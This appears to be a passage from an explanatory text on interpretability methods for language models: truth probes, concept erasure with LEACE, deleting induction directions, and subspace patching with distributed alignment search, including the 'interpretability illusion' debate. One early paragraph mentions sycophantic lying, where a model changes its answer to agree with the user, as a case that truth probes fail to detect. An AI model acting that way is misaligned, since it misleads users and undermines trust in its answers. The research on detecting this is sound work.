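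Wording alone predicts the truth of statements about the locations of cities no better than chance. Some probes also transfer well between datasets. Marks and Tegmark trained difference-of-means probes for Llama-2 on both kinds of number comparison and tested them on Spanish–English translations. The probes were 97 per cent accurate, compared with 49 per cent from wording alone. A probe that had learned only the wording of number comparisons could not have reached this accuracy.

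A model may represent a concept even when the wording of the text predicts that concept as well as a probe does. Garg found that wording predicts a user's age in a set of artificial conversations with 98 per cent accuracy, the same as a published probe. The probe's score therefore doesn't show whether the model represents the user's age. Testing this requires conversations in which the wording doesn't reveal the age.

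Comparing layers can reveal a mistake that testing on ordinary held-out examples misses. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". From layer 4 onwards, the probes had an almost perfect AUC on new statements of the same kind. But in layers 4 to 10, their AUC on negated statements was close to 0, meaning they ranked nearly all false statements above true ones. A direction that represented only whether a city and a country belong together would produce this result. From the middle layers on, the same method gave probes that also worked on negated statements.

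A probe trained on claims about how many of two cities are in a country also generalized poorly to lists of five cities, with an AUC of 0.57, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on the longer lists. When the prompt asked the model whether a statement was correct, instead of just presenting it, the probe directions for simple facts were nearly orthogonal to the original ones. A low cosine alone does not mean that two probes disagree, as the comparison of (1, 10) with (1, −10) shows, but the original probes also performed much worse on the new prompts in some layers.

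Studies disagree about whether there is a general truth direction. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes for different tasks were nearly orthogonal and that training on several tasks did not produce a probe that worked on a new one. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found better transfer in Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction or ethics generally worked on the other four types. They failed (AUC of about 0.55) on sycophantic lying, where the model changes its answer to agree with the user. But a single probe trained on all the domains worked well on every one.

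The two results are compatible because the 2025 study left the target task out of the training mixture, whereas Ying and colleagues trained their joint probe on examples from every domain. Their result shows that one direction can separate true from false in all of these domains, but not that it would work in a domain missing from the training data, as a lie detector would need it to.

Ying and colleagues explain the failures by proposing that general and domain-specific truth directions coexist. After removing four general directions, they could still train accurate probes for individual domains, but these probes performed near chance on other domains. Training a model as a chat assistant also changed how the directions were arranged. Probes trained on four of the truth types had an AUC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base versions of Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the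 chat versions.

Adding the domain-specific directions to activations made the model more confident in correct answers, while adding a general direction made it slightly worse. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may play no causal part in the model's truthfulness. But they got both kinds of direction from probes, which are filters for reading a concept from activations, so the general direction may have failed because it is a poor direction to add to them. Repeating the experiment with difference-of-means directions would help distinguish between these explanations.

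## Deleting or exchanging a subspace to test what it does

A probe can recover a concept from an activation even if the model never uses that information. To test whether the model uses it, researchers delete only the part of the activation that lies in the concept's subspace, or exchange it for the corresponding part of another input's activation, and measure the effect on the output.

### Deletion by projection

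If the columns of V form an orthonormal basis of the subspace, deletion replaces an activation x with

x − VVᵀx,

which subtracts the projection and keeps the remainder. Every input then has the same content in the subspace, namely zero. Because features overlap, deletion also removes a small part of many other features.

Deleting a subspace sets the activation's component in it to zero, which can be a very unusual value for the model. Suppose the activation is (10, 1) for some inputs and (10, −1) for others. The first coordinate is the same for all of them, but deleting it changes the size of the second if the model then divides by the root mean square of the coordinates. This normalisation turns (10, 1) into (1.41, 0.14) and (0, 1) into (0, 1.41), so after the deletion the second coordinate reaches the next layer ten times as large. Subtracting VVᵀ(x − μ) instead, where μ is the mean activation,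 avoids this by setting the component to its average.

Deleting a subspace at a single layer may also not fully remove a concept, because later components can write it back into the residual stream, for example by copying it from another position. Researchers who want thorough removal therefore delete the subspace at every layer.

### Least-squares concept erasure

Deleting a probe's direction often leaves enough information for a second probe to detect the concept. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) gives a formula that removes, in one step, everything a linear probe could learn about the concept. The formula relies on a theorem that a linear probe trained with a convex loss, such as cross-entropy, can do no better than a constant guess if and only if all classes have the same mean activation.

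Many maps make the class means equal. Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) is the one that changes the activations least, as measured by the average squared distance:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ).

The matrix W whitens the activations, rescaling them to have variance 1 in every direction. P is the orthogonal projection onto the span of the whitened differences between each class mean and μ, and W⁺ undoes the whitening.

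With two classes, the formula reduces to

r(x) = x − δ · w·(x − μ) / (w·δ),

where δ is the difference between the class means and w = Σ⁻¹δ. LEACE therefore uses the filter w to estimate how much of the concept an activation contains, then subtracts that amount along the pattern δ.

In the example from the previous section, δ is (1, 1) and w points along (1, 1/9), because the second coordinate is much noisier. If an activation differs from the mean by (a, b), LEACE subtracts 0.9a + 0.1b from each coordinate, while orthogonal deletion of (1, 1) subtracts ½a + ½b. For a deviation of (0, 6), which is probably noise, LEACE leaves (−0.6, 5.4) and orthogonal deletion leaves (−3, 3). Both methods make the class means equal, but the average squared change to an activation is 2.3 for LEACE and 5.5 for orthogonal deletion.

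### Why k classes need at most k − 1 dimensions

Subtracting the overall mean from each class mean and multiplying the difference by the class's frequency gives k vectors for k classes. An affine map makes the class means equal exactly when its matrix sends all k vectors to zero. The overall mean is the frequency-weighted average of the class means, so the k vectors add up to zero. Each one is therefore minus the sum of the others, and together they span at most k − 1 dimensions.

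Removing one direction is enough to keep a linear probe from detecting a concept with two classes. For 18 parts of speech in the language model BERT, Belrose and colleagues had to remove 17 dimensions. The older method, which repeatedly trains probes and deletes their directions, removed 360 dimensions in 20 rounds, and a new probe could still predict the part of speech better than always guessing the most common one.

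The difference in subspace size affected the conclusions. When the researchers erased part-of-speech information from one layer of BERT at a time, the older method did the most damage at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11. The layer 6 result is hard to attribute to parts of speech, because the older method deleted 360 dimensions, which removes much other information too.

### What remains after linear erasure

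Activations can still carry information about the class when the class means are equal. Suppose the activations of one class are always at 0 along some axis, while the other class's are at −1 or 1 equally often. Both means are 0, so LEACE changes nothing. Two ReLU neurons can still separate the classes perfectly by computing ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|, and every MLP layer has thousands of neurons that could do something similar.

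Belrose and colleagues doubt that any general method can prevent all nonlinear functions from recovering a concept without ruining the activation. Earlier nonlinear erasure methods prevented one family of nonlinear functions from recovering a concept, but not others.

Even a linear score can remain informative, because the theorem concerns the average of a convex loss. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still be useful for ranking when the class means are equal. For example, suppose one class always scores 0, while the other scores 1 in 90 per cent of cases and −9 in the rest. Both classes average 0, but a threshold of 0.5 classifies 95 per cent of examples correctly if the classes are equally common. An ordinary probe would miss this because a convex loss penalises the few scores of −9 so heavily.

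The concept may also survive within subgroups. Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to erase gender from BERT's representations of short biographies, and used a classifier to predict each person's profession. The typical gap between the classifier's accuracy for women and men in the same profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but rose again to 0.158 after they retrained the classifier on the erased representations. LEACE had made the overall means for women and men equal, but the means for female and male nurses could still differ. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* therefore distinguishes erasing a concept overall from erasing it within each class of the task.

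### Erasing parts of speech from every layer

Belrose and colleagues also erased part-of-speech information from the input to every layer of seven language models. They fitted the erasure one layer at a time, starting with the first, because each erasure changes the activations that later layers receive. The table shows the resulting loss for four of the models, in bits per byte of text. For comparison, it also shows the loss after deleting a random subspace of the same dimension and after spectral attribute removal (SAL), which also makes the class means equal but does not adjust for correlations between coordinates.

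| | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia-160M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Random subspace | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| LEACE | 1.73 | 1.96 | 2.79 | 3.20 |
| SAL | 3.24 | 3.16 | 3.53 | 4.69 |
| Token frequencies only | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

The researchers conclude that language models rely heavily on linearly encoded part-of-speech information. They note that using SAL alone would have exaggerated this reliance, because SAL erases the same concept as the other method but does more damage to everything else.

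LEACE probably exaggerates it too, at least in Pythia. Both Pythia models in the table end up predicting worse than a model that ignores context and uses only the frequency of each token. Losing parts of speech alone should not hurt prediction more than losing the whole context. The random subspaces are also a weak control, because they have the right dimension but may contain far less of the activations' variance. A random 17-dimensional subspace of a 4,096-dimensional stream contains on average 0.4 per cent of an activation's squared length.

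### Two directions that induction needs

Deletion can also start from the weights instead of a labelled concept. Wang, whose map of connections between components appeared earlier, looked for directions that a whole model needs for induction. The method has three steps:

1. Score every direction v by the sum of its squared composition scores with all the heads' query, key, value and output matrices, and with the embeddings and unembedding. This sum equals vᵀSv for a matrix S computed from the weights, so the highest-scoring orthogonal directions are the leading eigenvectors of S.
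2. Keep the top ten.
3. From these, choose the two with the highest ratio of squared score with the position embeddings to squared score with the token embeddings. The reason is that induction depends on where tokens are, and deleting directions that carry token identity would harm all predictions.

Pythia has no position embeddings, so Wang used position vectors estimated from activations. The directions chosen for that model therefore do not come from the weights alone.

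Wang deleted the resulting plane at the input of every layer and before the unembedding. The measure of induction was again the drop in loss from a block of random tokens to its exact copy. Each cell in the table gives the percentage by which the deletion reduced this drop, followed by the increase in loss on ordinary text, in nats. The comparison planes are spanned by two random directions, the two coordinates with the largest values, or the top two principal components of the activations.

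| Model | Wang's plane | Random plane | Outlier coordinates | Activation PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 92.3 / 1.6 | 0.2 / 0.1 | 57.5 / 4.2 | 87.4 / 7.0 |
| GPT-2 medium | 82.5 / 3.4 | 1.3 / 0.1 | 71.2 / 5.1 | 88.5 / 7.7 |
| GPT-2 large | 81.8 / 1.3 | 0.1 / 0.0 | −19.0 / 1.8 | 86.6 / 3.4 |
| Pythia-160m | 95.8 / 8.1 | 3.0 / 0.2 | 35.4 / 2.4 | 42.0 / 3.8 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 85.9 / 9.7 | 0.2 / 0.0 | 83.5 / 6.9 | 78.0 / 7.2 |
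| Pythia-6.9B | 89.5 / 8.6 | 0.2 / 0.0 | 36.5 / 8.4 | 84.5 / 8.2 |

Removing two dimensions eliminates 82 to 96 per cent of induction in all six models. In the GPT-2 models, the effect is also fairly selective. Activation PCA removes about as much induction but raises the loss on ordinary text by more than twice as much. In GPT-2 small, deleting Wang's plane raises the loss on the first random block only from 12.56 to 12.84, but raises the loss on the copy from 0.25 to 11.89. The model still handles unpredictable tokens much as before but loses most of the benefit of the repetition.

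The Pythia results do not show that the deletion affects induction selectively. Guessing uniformly among some 50,000 tokens gives a loss of about 10.8 nats, and the deletion adds 8 to 10 nats to the model's original loss. A model damaged this badly would probably lose induction along with most of its other abilities. In Pythia-2.8B, deleting the two main directions of the estimated position vectors removed more induction than deleting Wang's plane (87.9 per cent) and raised the loss on text by less (6.5 nats).

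Random planes are too easy a comparison here, since deleting them barely affects the model. A more informative test would compare planes whose deletion raises the loss on ordinary text equally, as Kuleshova and colleagues did for the directions that the unembedding barely reads. In GPT-Neo, however, deleting even random planes removed 60 to 98 per cent of induction, so the test could not single out any plane and Wang left the model out of the table.

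### Exchanging a subspace

Deletion can only make something worse, and many kinds of damage do that. An exchange tests a more specific prediction, because the model should give the answer that belongs to the other input. In subspace patching, researchers run the model on inputs A and B, then run it on B again with the activation

x_B + VVᵀ(x_A − x_B).

The resulting activation has A's content in the subspace and B's content everywhere else. In the name task described earlier, A might name Mary before John, while B reverses the order, with "Mary" as the correct answer to both. If A's content along a direction makes later heads avoid the name in the second position, inserting that content into B, where Mary is second, should make the model answer "John".

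Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds the subspace by training. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced it to replace a brute-force search over sets of neurons. Researchers first write an algorithm that the model might follow, such as "find the name that appears twice, then give the other one". For each pair of inputs, the algorithm predicts how the answer to one should change when a variable takes the value it has on the other. Gradient descent then adjusts V, with the model's weights fixed, to make patching produce these answers as often as possible. Interchange accuracy is the share of patches that give the predicted answer.

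*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the most general version, in which the search learns an invertible map that splits the activation into one subspace for each variable and a remainder that should not affect behaviour. The original method required researchers to choose the dimension of each subspace by hand. A later version in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns the dimension along with the directions.

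Geiger and colleagues found perfect matches in small networks trained to detect whether things are equal or whether one word's meaning entails another's. But the entailment representation was less abstract than it looked, because they could break it down into representations of the individual words. A subspace can therefore pass the test for one variable while the network stores something more detailed in it.

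### A direction that works for the wrong reason

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that a patch can produce the right answer through a direction the model normally does not use. Its simplest example is a network that copies its input, a number x. The network computes the hidden state (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, where h₂ and h₃ are the second and third hidden coordinates. The output is 2 × 0 + x = x, so the third coordinate carries the number. The first coordinate does not affect the output, and the second is always zero.

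Now patch along (1, 1, 0) from x = −1 into x = 1:

1. The hidden states are (−1, 0, −1) and (1, 0, 1), and their difference is (−2, 0, −2).
2. The projection of this difference onto the line through (1, 1, 0) is (−1, −1, 0).
3. Adding it to (1, 0, 1) gives (0, −1, 1).
4. The output is 2 × (−1) + 1 = −1.

The patch flips the output from 1 to −1, as if the direction stored the number, even though the direction doesn't involve the third coordinate. The first coordinate differs between the inputs but doesn't affect the output, while the second could affect the output but is the same for every input. Because the direction combines the two, patching along it uses the difference in the first coordinate to set the second to a value it never has in normal use.

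Makelov and colleagues call the first kind of direction causally disconnected and the second dormant. An MLP layer has many directions of both kinds. In GPT-2 small, the layer's output matrix maps 3,072 neuron activations to 768 stream coordinates, so its null space has at least 2,304 dimensions. When an earlier component writes a feature into the stream, some of the variation that feature causes in the neurons usually falls in this null space. The output matrix also has full rank, so for any direction in the stream, some pattern of neuron activations can write it. The researchers therefore expect such illusory directions in most MLP layers between a component that writes a feature and one that reads it.

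### Evidence from GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for the direction that carries name position in GPT-2 small. They trained DAS on the neurons of the layer 8 MLP, which earlier work had found unimportant for this task, and separately on the residual stream after that layer. Both lie between the heads that write the position signal and the mover heads that read it.

The measure is the logit difference, which is the score of the correct name minus the score of the other name. It averages about 3.5 before patching, so a patch that reduces it to 0.7 removes 80 per cent of it. If a patch removes more than 100 per cent, the model prefers the other name on average. The last column gives the interchange accuracy.

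| Part exchanged | Logit difference removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| – only the part that the output matrix reads | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| – only the part in its null space | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| – only the part that the mover heads' queries read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
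| – only the part that they do not read | 13.9% | 0.4% |

Removing the part of the MLP direction that cannot affect the output eliminates most of the direction's effect, as in the copying network. Exchanging the whole MLP does not move the model towards the other name at all. The direction in the residual stream passes both checks. It also has a cosine of 0.78 with the gradient of the mover heads' attention, the direction that shifts their attention between the two names most efficiently.

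The MLP might still carry the position signal in two subspaces whose effects normally cancel. Exchanging the whole layer would then have no effect, while patching only one of the subspaces would. Makelov and colleagues accept that this is possible but think it unlikely, because they could find a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. Finding such a direction is therefore poor evidence of what the trained weights have learned.

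The paper found the same pattern for factual recall in the larger GPT2-XL. Patching one direction in an MLP could make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The effect disappeared when they patched only the part of that direction that affects the MLP's output, or when they patched the whole MLP activation.

This result is also relevant to methods that edit facts by adding a rank-one matrix to an MLP's output weights. In layers 20 to 35, Makelov and colleagues could closely imitate such an edit by intervening along one direction, but the intervention failed almost completely when they removed the part of that direction in the null space. This would explain an earlier observation that edits can succeed in layers where the model does not seem to store the fact.

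### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. Real activations vary in directions that later weights ignore, so a direction that represents a variable well can easily lie partly in the null space of those weights. They argue that the test for illusions would also label the third coordinate of the copying network an illusion, though everyone agrees that this coordinate carries the number.

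To show this, they split (0, 0, 1) into a part in the null space of the output weights, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a readable part, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching only the readable part from −1 into 1 gives 0.6 instead of −1, so it loses 80 per cent of the effect.

That calculation uses the readable part at its shortened length. Makelov and colleagues define the check as patching along the line the readable part spans, which requires rescaling it to length 1. The output is then −1, and the third coordinate passes. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would make the loss larger, but in this example it removes the loss. The illusory direction (1, 1, 0) also passes, because its readable part lies on the same line. This network's output weights read only one direction, so the check cannot distinguish good directions from bad ones. The check is more informative in GPT-2, where an MLP's output matrix reads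 768 directions.

The second objection is that the MLP result is too weak to need an explanation. The patch changed only 4.2 per cent of answers, in a model that solves 91.6 per cent of the examples, and Wu and colleagues count this as a null result. They also point out that a large relative change in the logit difference can be trivial. If the model gives the correct name a probability of 0.505 and a patch lowers this to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by half but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a signal, so a component whose patch consistently halves the logit difference matters even if patching it alone rarely changes the answer.

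The objection to the experiment on facts is stronger because Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. In a space of thousands of dimensions, some direction will almost always produce one desired answer. Wu and colleagues note that such a direction is consistent with the uninteresting algorithm "return the other input's answer", and that DAS should be trained on many examples and tested on new ones. This criticism does not apply to the name experiment, which tested directions on new names, objects and sentence templates.

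The two groups largely agree on the facts about GPT-2 small. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and found an interchange accuracy of 4 per cent in the MLP. In the stream, accuracy rose from 11 per cent before layer 8 to 69 per cent after it, and it was 48 per cent in the output of that layer's attention heads. No single head in the layer exceeded 0 per cent, and the two heads known to matter most stayed below 20 per cent together, so the signal is spread over many heads.

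### Several directions can pass the same test

The copying network also shows that a perfect score determines little. The table lists four directions and the result of patching along each from x = −1 into x = 1.

| Direction | Patched hidden state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| (1, 1, 0) | (0, −1, 1) | −1 |
| (0, 2, 1) | (1, −0.8, 0.6) | −1 |
| (1, 0, 1) | (−1, 0, −1) | −1 |

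All four directions have an interchange accuracy of 100 per cent for every pair of inputs. So does any other direction (a, b, c) of length 1 for which (a + c)(2b + c) = 1, and there are infinitely many of these. Only (1, 0, 1) produces a hidden state that the network can reach without intervention, so even the third coordinate, supposedly the good direction, takes the network outside its normal range.

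The choice of coordinates also affects which direction counts as the real one. Makelov and colleagues show that after a rotation of the hidden layer, (1, 1, 0) takes the role of the third coordinate, and of the other two rotated coordinates, one is disconnected and the other dormant. They argue that real transformers leave less freedom in choosing coordinates, because attention heads and MLP layers are separate and tend to do different jobs. A rotation that made the MLP direction look natural would have to mix coordinates from different components.

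*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examines more generally whether an explanation of a network is unique. It describes the strategy behind DAS as choosing an algorithm, then searching for subspaces that match its variables. A perfect score means that interventions on the algorithm and on the network always have the same effect. Such a score supports the algorithm as a description of the network's behaviour under those interventions, but other subspaces or algorithms may score equally well.

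### Checking channels found from the weights

A direction is less likely to combine a disconnected part with a dormant one if researchers did not optimise it for its patching effect. For example, Merullo and colleagues found inhibition channels by comparing weights. Exchanging these channels between prompts removed 97.5 per cent of the logit difference and changed 35 per cent of the answers.

Merullo and colleagues compare this with two earlier results, from exchanging the whole layer-8 MLP (−8 and 0 per cent) and an optimised direction in the stream (111.5 and 45.1 per cent). The channels come close to the second result, which supports the view that they carry much of the position signal. However, that result is for the gradient direction, and the direction that DAS trained in the stream does considerably better, at 140.7 and 74.8 per cent. The MLP result is also a poor baseline, because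 it does not show what exchanging an arbitrary set of channels would do.

The figures of 97.5 and 35 per cent are consistent. Removing nearly all of the logit difference leaves the two names about equally likely on average, so many prompts will still get the original answer, which the 97.5 per cent figure alone would not show.

### Controls for a sound test

The most useful comparison for a deletion is to remove another subspace of the same dimension whose deletion harms the model's performance on ordinary text equally. If deleting the chosen subspace harms the studied ability far more, general damage cannot explain the difference. Setting the activations' component in the subspace to its mean as well as to zero shows whether the harm comes from losing information or from giving later layers an unusual input.

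An exchange needs different checks:

- Exchange the subspace between two inputs for which the concept has the same value. The answer should not change.
- Exchange the whole component. If this has no effect but one direction inside the component does, the direction may be illusory or may normally be cancelled by another.
- Where later weights have a known null space, remove the part of the direction that lies in it and patch again.
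- Check whether the patched activation resembles activations that occur on real inputs.
- Train on many examples, test on new ones with different wording, and repeat the search with random weights in the component.

Makelov and colleagues recommend searching for subspaces in the residual stream. Every update to a token position passes through it, so an earlier component can't bypass a patch there the way it can bypass one inside an MLP. They also traced which components write to the direction they found, and these were the same inhibition heads that earlier work had identified by other means. They could not have learned this from a good patching score alone.
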